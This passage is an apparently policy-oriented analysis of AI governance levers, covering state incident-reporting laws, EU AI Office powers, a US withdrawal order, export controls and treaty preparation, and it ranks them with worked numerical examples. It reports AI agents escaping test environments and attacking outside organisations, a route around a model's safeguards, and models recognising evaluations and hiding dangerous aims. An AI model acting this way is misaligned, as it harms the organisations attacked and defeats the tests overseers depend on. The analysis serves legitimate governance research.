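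Reporting deadlines also start only when a company knows enough to report. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If a company isn't watching its agents closely, a 72-hour deadline won't make it discover an incident any sooner.

The 10²⁶ threshold leaves another gap because, as Kaplan reported, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. The California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The gap will also grow as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2027 could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2025 model that took 10²⁶. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government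 Should Answer* therefore recommends using compute only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and a power to update the criteria.

### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act gives regulators much more authority. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models directly, and order companies to reduce risks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can request source code and, in the extreme case, make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

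The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or access can cost 1% or €7.5 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would therefore risk a fine of up to $600 million. Its first violation in New York would cost at most $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 34 staff on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team. The Office also faces a dispute about whether the Act covers models that companies are still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules apply to a model in testing only if it gets out of the test environment and affects the EU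 market.

The first cases may settle the question. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat such incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the law apply somewhat earlier.

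### Have the laws changed what companies do?

So far there is little evidence that they have. California's first public summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's will follow one year later and Illinois's two years later. All three summaries will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company's models were involved.

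Safety frameworks are a poor test of what disclosure laws achieve because most frontier companies published them before any law required it. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Illinois will let a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, so a disclosure law evidently doesn't hold a company to its earlier promises.

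Companies have shown some signs of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they meet the Act's requirements. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions about their escaped agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states anyway. But none of this shows that a company has trained a model differently or held one back because of a transparency law.

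### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

This record fits Dickens's view that weak rules can do little about misalignment directly. He wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, and he supports weak rules mainly because they could make stronger ones possible. Regulators have to know who can build advanced AI before they can restrict it. Published test results and protected whistleblowers make the public more likely to hear about frightening behavior while there is still time to respond. Politicians who have passed a mild law may also be more willing to consider a strict one.

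Dickens admits that the evidence for this last effect is poor. The most rigorous research he found is a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed and sometimes pointed in the opposite direction. They also concern individuals, who may behave differently from legislatures. Dickens can think of some weak regulations that preceded strong ones and others that did not. Even when strong regulations followed, a shift in public attitudes might have produced both the weak and the strong ones.

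The state laws give some support to each side. Illinois copied most of California's law and added audits. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted the audit requirement. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that in September New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering additions to the RAISE Act, including emergency shutdown mechanisms, which the attack might well have prompted.

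California's weak law gave Illinois something to build on, but it had earlier given New York a reason to weaken its own law. New York's original law set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how an amendment cut these by 90%, bringing them closer to California's, and delayed enforcement until 2027.

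Weak rules might also satisfy the demand for action, because politicians can say they have already dealt with AI. Suppose a weak law directly lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while a strong law would lower it by five. If passing the weak law reduces the chance of the strong one by more than two percentage points, it does net harm. If it raises that chance by two points, its total benefit doubles. None of the evidence Dickens cites is precise enough to show an effect that small, so his argument rests on judgement.

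He concludes that a campaign group gives up almost nothing by endorsing a bill like SB 53, since no stronger bill is competing with it. He thinks spending a year campaigning for such a bill is harder to justify, because the same effort could go towards a strong law.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Illinois's audits will check only whether a company follows its own framework and has adequate internal controls. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company chooses the auditor and writes the framework. An audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but a developer that had promised very little could still pass. Dickens worries that mandatory frameworks encourage companies to promise little.

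Testing the models themselves is more direct, but a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. Suppose that one in ten new models has dangerous hidden aims, and that a test flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test nine times out of ten and then hide their aims, the test catches only 8% of them. A model that passes now has a 9.7% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as the 10% chance before the test. An official who still believed the 80% figure would underestimate the danger by a factor of about four.

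Dickens says that models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, and that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would be smart enough to fool its tests. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the changes may remove a dangerous aim or only train the model to hide it.

Tests can still reveal a lot about current models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so being tested did not stop them from misbehaving. A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. A regulator could reasonably block a model that fails, but should not treat a pass as proof of safety. It would also need evidence from everyday use. Incident reports provide some of this evidence, but Dickens points out that they depend on luck, since the first serious incident may go unnoticed or come too late.

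### The June 2026 withdrawal order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

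The order gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could do the same, and that recalling models on these grounds would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

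Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the warning had apparently come from Amazon. It called the decision arbitrary because no formal test or agreed threshold supported it, and said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated technique. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1. During the same period, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request.

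The episode shows that the US government can cut off hundreds of millions of people from a frontier model within hours, and that a company will comply and fix the problem in less than three weeks. No transparency law has produced a comparable response. This speed matters because a procedure that took months would be useless if a public model began to behave dangerously.

But export law is badly suited to misalignment. The government was apparently concerned about misuse, and its order restricted access by nationality. American employees could legally have kept using both models inside the company, where a misaligned model might do the most damage. The order led to a general shutdown only because Anthropic had no way to separate its American customers from the rest.

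An order to a company may also fail to stop its agents. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, people usually lacked the technical means to stop agents, and the legal authority to stop economic and informational harms. The figures are rough, and most of the incidents had nothing to do with hidden aims. Still, they support Perez's recommendation that governments require companies to maintain ways of shutting down their agents. Only seven of the 40 laws and other instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

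If a government has emergency power but publishes no rules for using it, companies can't know what standard to meet, and officials can use the power to punish critics or protect friends. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later administrations. Companies would also have good reason not to report a flaw if doing so might get a model withdrawn without any right of appeal, so the power could undermine the measures meant to reveal danger.

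The federal government has since made its process more regular but hardly more open. An executive order signed a week before the Fable directive had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and expressly declined to create mandatory licensing. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't make it public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out models that anyone can download. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system without a basis in statute.

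Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately on specified evidence, then require them to give reasons and defend the decision in court within days. The statute could also cover a company's internal use of the model and set out what the company must show before switching it back on. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

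### Expertise inside government

Officials who have only hours to decide need to understand AI beforehand. Marsh wrote that in 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches of the US government understood what was happening in AI. He proposes a joint select committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating how rapid AI progress might unfold. The committee would have its own staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. Agencies could also borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits or create a reserve corps. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to receive at least $84 million a year and be able to advise senior officials directly.

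Money is only part of the difficulty. Marsh expects low government salaries, political loyalty tests and managers who don't understand AI to drive good candidates away. Experts also help only if decision-makers consult them. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so some officials must have known the model well. Nothing published shows whether they had any say in the June order.

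Knowing more could also help officials write bad rules or take control of the AI industry. Marsh considers this a minor risk, partly because he thinks that the United States is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret.

### Protecting model weights

Better protection for model weights seems clearly worthwhile, because a thief who copies them wipes out much of the developer's lead and may remove the model's safeguards. No government order can recover the copy. The state laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but set no minimum standard. The Institute for Progress wants defence and intelligence agencies to help write security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Dickens also supports strong requirements, but he thinks effective ones would have to be very restrictive and that even the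 best current security can't keep out sophisticated thieves.

Marsh is less sure that security strong enough to resist foreign governments would reduce risk overall. Bad security works a little like transparency, because leaks and thefts show outsiders how far a company has progressed. A company with perfect security could automate its research and start improving its models very rapidly without anyone outside knowing.

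Better security also makes racing more profitable. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it. If the developer expects a rival to steal the model after six months, it expects to lose $4 billion and might not build it. If better security delays the rival until month 18, the developer makes $8 billion. Fear of theft doesn't seem to discourage companies much, since they have committed enormous sums to computing even though their security remains imperfect.

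The argument about secrecy is stronger, but theft is a bad way to keep the public informed because a spy who steals a model tells a rival government about it, not Congress or the developer's home regulator. Confidential reports on internal use could give regulators better information without spreading the model. These reports would not reassure Beijing, which might fear a hidden American breakthrough more once its spies could no longer look for one. Governments that demand tighter security should therefore also require developers to disclose internal progress, and share some of that information with rivals if that is safe.

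### Why low-risk measures tend to be weak

Incident reports, whistleblower protection, published frameworks and government expertise leave every decision about a model to the company, so they do very little directly and have few ways to cause serious harm. They take some staff time and might reassure people too much. Even a rule that changes one release decision in a hundred can't do much good or much harm. The power to withdraw a model, however, overrides the company completely, so officials can use it to prevent a disaster or to take a useful and safe product away from millions of people.

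Information is more valuable when someone can act on it. Dickens can't see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve by itself, although a government would need it to restrict those runs. Suppose whistleblower protection creates a 10% chance that a hidden danger comes to light in time, and there is a 5% chance that the government would then stop the model. The protection would prevent the danger one time in 200. If clear legal authority and the expertise to use it raised the chance of government action to 50%, the same protection would work one time in 20.

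## Comparing the levers under different assumptions

No lever is best under every assumption. Preparing for a verifiable agreement does well in the widest range of cases, because little is lost if no agreement follows. Export controls vary the most in how well they do. They can be the best option or one of the worst, depending mainly on how likely a deal with China is and whether American companies would use a longer lead to make AI safer.

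| Lever | Weakest premise | Worst plausible harm | Can a government undo the harm? | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | American developers spend the extra lead on safety | A verifiable deal with China becomes impossible | Partly; smuggled chips stay hidden | Within months |
| Equipment controls | Allies join, and AGI is still years away | China builds an equipment industry that nobody else can restrict | No | After several years |
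| Talks and treaty preparation | Both governments come to want a deal | False reassurance delays stronger measures | Mostly | Incident reports within months, verification tools in years |
| Binding treaty | Inspectors catch cheating before it pays | The treaty collapses into a faster race, or enforcing it starts a war | No | After years of negotiation, unless a crisis speeds it up |
| Pacing | Nobody less careful overtakes the companies that slow down | A reckless developer takes the lead | Partly; repeal is quick, but regaining a lead is not | Within months |
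| Transparency and testing | Someone with power acts on the findings | A passed test reassures people about a dangerous model | Mostly | Over one to three years |
| Emergency powers | Officials choose the right model, and withdrawing it ends the danger | Political abuse, which also leads companies to hide flaws | Partly | Within hours |

Even a lever that should act quickly can depend on how the other country responds. When the US decided to allow sales of H200 chips to China, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that this could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years within 2026 alone, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out.

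### Why published rankings differ

Most published rankings of these levers come from people who take misalignment seriously, but the rankings still conflict. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research avoids a single ranking. His 2025 essay *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* uses labels similar to the AI Futures Project's but sorts the plans by how much political will they need. With enough will, governments agree to slow down for about a decade. With less, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, or a leading company uses a lead of some months for it. With very little, a few worried employees do what they can inside a company that won't slow down.

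| Who | Top priority | View of chip controls | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Expertise in government and preparation for a deal | Unsure whether they help or harm | A deal is far better than a race, and controls could prevent one |
| Dickens | A global ban on superintelligence | Close to a "free win" | Slowing rivals makes a pause easier to arrange |
| Institute for Progress | A package of 23 preparatory measures | Tighten them | A longer lead provides both time and leverage |
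| Anthropic, in May 2026 | Tighter controls and an end to distillation | Tighten them | Democracies must lead, and talks go best when they do |
| MIRI | An international halt | Use them against countries outside the halt | Alignment is too hard to solve within a short lead |
| Greenblatt | Depends on the political will available | Most relevant if the US government is trying to build a lead | Governments and companies will do only so much |

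Dickens thinks chip controls make a pause easier to coordinate because they reduce competitive pressure, while Marsh fears they could make it harder. Both want an international agreement above all, so evidence about how controls affect negotiations could resolve their disagreement.

The Institute for Progress shares Marsh's interest in chip registries, verification and talks, but it expects much more from controls. It puts the current lead at about eight months and America's compute advantage at about tenfold. It thinks tighter controls could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead, and that stopping distillation could add about seven more. In its best case, the lead would exceed two years. The simple model of the lead yields a similar estimate for the controls. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as the institute thinks it may, a tenfold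 larger compute advantage adds about seven months. Someone who expects controls to triple the lead will accept more damage to diplomacy than someone who expects them to add three months.

Anthropic's May paper ranked the levers for a different purpose. It listed three areas for action: closing loopholes in export controls, stopping distillation, and promoting exports of American AI. It did not list pacing or a treaty. Amodei added pacing in September but kept the controls, so the company's priorities have changed more than its view of China.

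MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about how much each extra year raises the chance of solving alignment. MIRI's leaders expect slow progress, which would make a short lead nearly useless, while the AI Futures Project thinks supervised AI researchers could speed up progress.

People who accept Greenblatt's scheme can still disagree about export controls. One might argue that the United States is more likely to build a lead than to sign a strong agreement, and that easing controls without getting anything in return would do little to make an agreement more likely. Another might reply that if the leading company won't slow down, its nationality makes little difference to misalignment risk, so controls help only if the United States both builds a lead and uses it to slow down.

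The value of educating officials, Marsh's top priority, also depends on what they learn. Education reduces risk if officials come to understand that AI could escape human control. If they learn only that AI could decide the balance of power, they may start a national race that they would never have started otherwise. A briefing that explains the military stakes but not the alignment problem could therefore do more harm than no briefing.

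### What surveys and forecasts add

No published survey appears to compare these levers by their effect on the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. Several come close, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", the average estimate fell by eight percentage points to 9% for misalignment, and by ten points to 7% for competitive dynamics, meaning harm from racing. The researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague and acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different policies. The experts evidently thought that policy could almost halve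 the risk from misalignment, but their answers don't show which policy would do it.

The effect of speed is clearer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The eight-point gap is not an estimate of the benefit of a pacing law. Progress might be slow because the technology turns out to be difficult, and a law that slowed only American companies would have different effects from a slowdown everywhere.

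The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts over roughly the same period and received 362 responses, a third of them incomplete. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that more than 70% expected a binding treaty to make AI governance more coherent, and a similar share expected a serious accident to do so. Respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China as something that might lead to a binding multilateral agreement, which supports giving priority to talks between the two countries. But 84% of those who gave their location were in North America, and more coherent governance would not necessarily reduce risk.

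The closest match is a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It aimed to identify the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that about 20 people took part, with five or six forecasting each question. They were most optimistic about rules to stop AI agents from improving themselves by calling on language models. Their median forecast for the chance of such self-improvement was 90% without these rules, 67% with them, and 60% with an added ban on openly releasing powerful models.

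Those forecasts cover only a step on the way to catastrophe, and they concern the simple agents of 2023. The workshop also used "export controls" to mean restrictions on releasing models, not on selling chips. Participants expected limits on compute to increase the number of developers at the frontier, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead. The group that studied this still thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm from extra competition. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on the transparency of large training runs by 2030.

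In late 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 229 people who knew about AI governance how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and 107 replied (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*). Such answers don't separate how much a goal would reduce risk from how much money it needs and who else is already funding it.

Researchers could run the missing survey, because a similar one exists for biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters estimated the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again under different AI capabilities and safeguards. For misalignment, researchers could ask participants to estimate the risk under each lever. They should also ask for the chance of a US-China agreement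 with and without tighter export controls, since much of the disagreement depends on that.

### A worked ranking

Without such a survey, an example with invented numbers can at least show which judgements matter. Its four scenarios differ in how hard alignment is and whether a deal is within reach. Alignment is "moderately hard" if a year or two of extra work on nearly finished systems would solve it, and "very hard" if even ten years would not. A deal is "within reach" if the American and Chinese governments would accept a verified slowdown once the groundwork was in place.

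Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is moderately hard and a 25% chance that a deal is within reach, and that the two are independent. The baseline is policy as it stood in December 2026, so "tighter controls" means tighter than those in place then. Each entry is the percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, with the regret in brackets. A minus sign means the lever raises the risk.

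| | Moderately hard, deal within reach (15%) | Moderately hard, no deal (45%) | Very hard, deal within reach (10%) | Very hard, no deal (30%) | Expected reduction | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls | −2 (7) | 2 (0) | −4 (14) | 0.5 (0) | 0.35 | −4 | 14 |
| Treaty preparation | 4 (1) | 0 (2) | 6 (4) | 0 (0.5) | 1.20 | 0 | 4 |
| Immediate push for a treaty | 5 (0) | −1 (3) | 10 (0) | −1.5 (2) | 0.85 | −1.5 | 3 |
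| US pacing law | 3 (2) | 1.5 (0.5) | 2 (8) | −1 (1.5) | 1.03 | −1 | 8 |
| Transparency and testing | 0.5 (4.5) | 0.5 (1.5) | 0.5 (9.5) | 0.5 (0) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| No change | 0 (5) | 0 (2) | 0 (10) | 0 (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The entries follow from the arguments for each lever. Export controls help most when a few extra months could decide the outcome and no deal is available, and they do the most damage when alignment is very hard and a deal could have stopped the race. Treaty preparation achieves nothing unless a deal is achievable. An immediate push for a treaty can achieve more, but a failed push may produce a weak agreement or discredit the idea of a treaty. A pacing law gives up part of the United States' lead, which is not worth it if alignment is very hard and China does not slow down.

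Treaty preparation has the best expected value. Transparency and testing have the best worst case, because in this example they never do harm. An immediate push for a treaty has the smallest maximum regret, but only because that measure doesn't account for the 75% chance that no deal is within reach. A government that used only this measure would start negotiating a treaty it expected to fail.

### What would reverse the order

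Treaty preparation scores 1.20 points, compared with 0.35 for tighter export controls. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Starting value | Controls overtake preparation if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a deal is within reach | 25% | It is below about 16% |
| Chance that alignment is very hard | 40% | Never; at 0% the two are level |
| Effect of controls when a deal is within reach | −2 and −4 points | They lower risk by more than 0.6 points in both cases |
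| Effect of controls when alignment is moderately hard and there is no deal | 2 points | It is above about 3.9 points |
| Effect of preparation when a deal is within reach | 4 and 6 points | It is less than about 29% of that |

The chance of a deal is the input most likely to reverse the order in practice. If it is 5%, export controls lower the risk by 1.19 points, compared with only 0.24 for preparation, which makes controls the best lever in the table. The chance that a deal is within reach must be at least as high as the AI Futures Project's 5–20% for Plan A, but people who broadly agree with the project could put it above or below 16%.

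If export controls did no harm to diplomacy, with both negative entries set to zero, they would lower the risk by 1.05 points, still less than preparation would. To rank first, they would have to make a deal somewhat more likely, as Anthropic expects, or American companies would have to use the extra lead much better than assumed in the starting numbers. Preparation could also lose its advantage if engineers can't finish the verification tools in time.

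The difficulty of alignment matters less to this comparison than to the choice between preparation and an immediate push for a treaty. If alignment is easier, export controls look better, but preparation stays useful because a deal also helps when the problem is moderately hard. If alignment were certain to be very hard, an immediate push would lower the risk by about 1.4 points and preparation by 1.5. If it were certain to be moderately hard, the push would lower the risk by only half a point.

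### Levers that help or hinder each other

A government can use several levers at once, but their effects don't just add up. Pacing and export controls strengthen each other because controls create usable time and pacing makes companies use it. In the worked example, adding their separate effects gives a reduction in risk of about 1.4 points. If a pacing law doubled the benefit of controls when alignment is moderately hard and there is no deal, the pair would lower risk by about 2.3 points, slightly more than pacing and treaty preparation together (2.2). But the pair would still raise risk by two points if alignment is very hard and a deal is within reach.

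Export controls can help talks if Washington is willing to ease them in return for concessions. NCAFP (2026), a paper from a US-China working group, lists easier high-tech export controls among the things Beijing wanted from its talks with President Trump. The Institute for Progress hopes a longer US lead will strengthen the American position in such talks. It also wants Congress to write the chip restrictions into law through the AI OVERWATCH Act. A law would assure allies and companies that the controls will last, but it would make it harder for Washington to offer to ease them. Congress could reconcile the two aims by allowing a waiver if China accepts verified limits on AI.

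Marsh prefers to combine equipment controls with looser controls on chips whose location or use can be verified. Equipment controls would slow China's own chip production, making monitored American chips more attractive. Another advantage, according to the Institute for Progress, is that if American firms design nearly all the world's AI chips, the Commerce Department can build much of a global registry from their sales records.

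This combination also has drawbacks. While chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one that American organisations can't use, so their lead shrinks. Marsh also warns that equipment controls could eventually strengthen China's equipment industry more than they initially held it back. And Beijing may refuse monitored chips, given how it treated the H200.

Domestic rules can help a government prepare for a treaty, because it can't promise to limit training runs it doesn't know about. Foreign inspectors could check reports on internal models and work with a domestic regulator. The Institute for Progress thinks the United States could already enforce domestic limits by threatening legal action, without new verification technology. However, a strict domestic limit could weaken the American negotiating position, because China would get much of the benefit of a treaty without signing one. Kokotajlo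 is less worried because he thinks slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China.

Some policies work against each other. The Institute for Progress wants faster construction of power plants and data centres, partly to keep America's lead in compute. MIRI's draft treaty would let its council limit chip production. A country that speeds up construction now will have more to monitor and more to give up when it later tries such a treaty, and the race will be faster if the treaty collapses.

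### How the order of steps matters

If the United States tightens export controls first, it risks harming diplomacy for little gain in safety should Congress never restrain American companies. If Congress restrains the companies first, China may catch up before new controls have any effect. Adopting the two measures together avoids both problems. A pacing law could also let regulators match the length of a slowdown to the actual US lead.

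In talks, the United States could offer China a framework for limiting AI and say in advance that it will tighten export controls if China refuses. Controls tied to a specific refusal, as sanctions on Russia are tied to its invasion of Ukraine, would look less like a permanent attempt to hold China back. The United States has restricted chips since 2022, so it can't make this offer before imposing any controls, but it could still tie new restrictions to a refusal. China might stall while it buys more chips, so the offer would need a deadline.

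Monitored chip sales should wait until the monitoring works. If Washington allows sales first and the location checks fail, it can't recover the chips. Equipment controls and a chip registry should start early because both achieve less the longer a government waits.

Governments can rarely follow such a plan exactly. Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House may each be pursuing a different strategy, and an election can interrupt any of them. This adds risk to any sequence that does harm if it stops halfway. Treaty preparation and incident reporting are good early steps partly because they are useful even if no other steps follow.

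### What an advocate or funder should rank first

A government should compare levers by how much each one lowers the risk. An advocate or funder should multiply that reduction by how much their own effort changes the chance that a government adopts the lever, which can give a very different answer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder's grant would raise the chance of tighter export controls only from 50% to 50.5%, because many powerful groups already support them. The same grant would raise the chance of serious treaty preparation from 20% to 23%, because few people work on it. Using the starting values in the worked example, the grant would lower the risk by 0.0018 points if spent on export controls and by 0.036 points if spent on preparation, about 20 times as much. If there is only a 5% chance that a deal is within reach, a government that could pick only one lever should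 prefer export controls. The funder should still slightly prefer preparation, because the grant would lower the risk by 0.0072 points there and by 0.0060 points if spent on export controls.

Some evidence suggests that advocacy for export controls is already crowded. Anthropic notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole for renting chips overseas. Another campaigner could hardly have added many votes. But the Senate had still not passed the bill by May, so a well-placed advocate might have achieved more there. By contrast, so few people work on verification that a grant to hire ten more would noticeably expand the field.

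Dickens prefers campaigning for strong rules for similar reasons, and adds that there may be little time left before superintelligence. He accepts that people's circumstances may matter more than any general ranking. For example, a former export control official might do more good by fixing the design of controls than by starting a new career in diplomacy.

A funder who can't tell whether a lever helps or harms has another reason to be careful. A government can balance tighter controls with talks, but a funder who pays only for campaigning for them has no say over whether the talks happen. Funding research into how controls affect negotiations might be a better use of the money, especially as the results would inform everyone else's choices.

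### The limits of scoring

A person's general outlook affects many entries in a scoring table at once, so changing one input at a time makes the ranking look more stable than it is. Someone who distrusts Beijing might lower the chance that a deal is within reach to 15%, halve the benefit of preparation, and raise the benefit of controls from two points to three for the case where alignment is moderately hard and there is no deal. None of these changes is extreme, but together they reverse the original order, putting export controls ahead by 1.28 points to 0.36.

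The example also counts only the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. It leaves out the harm from a war between the United States and China, the delay of new medicines when AI development slows, and lasting authoritarian dominance, which is Anthropic's main reason for supporting export controls. The table could include a column for each, but readers would then have to decide how to weigh the harms against each other.

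Figures such as 0.35 and 1.20 look far more precise than the guesses behind them. Suppose controls could lower the risk by anywhere from zero to four points when alignment is moderately hard and there is no deal. Their expected effect would then range from raising the risk by 0.55 points to lowering it by 1.25. Changing this one uncertain entry can therefore make controls look harmful overall or more effective than preparation.

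*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that forecasts of AI existential risk are far too unreliable to be useful. This is a strong objection to presenting the expected reductions as estimates, but a weaker one to using the table to find thresholds, which doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. People still have to judge which side of a threshold a probability falls on. Someone who considers a deal with China "unlikely" has to decide whether that means 10% or 20%, because in this example the order of export controls and treaty preparation reverses between the two.
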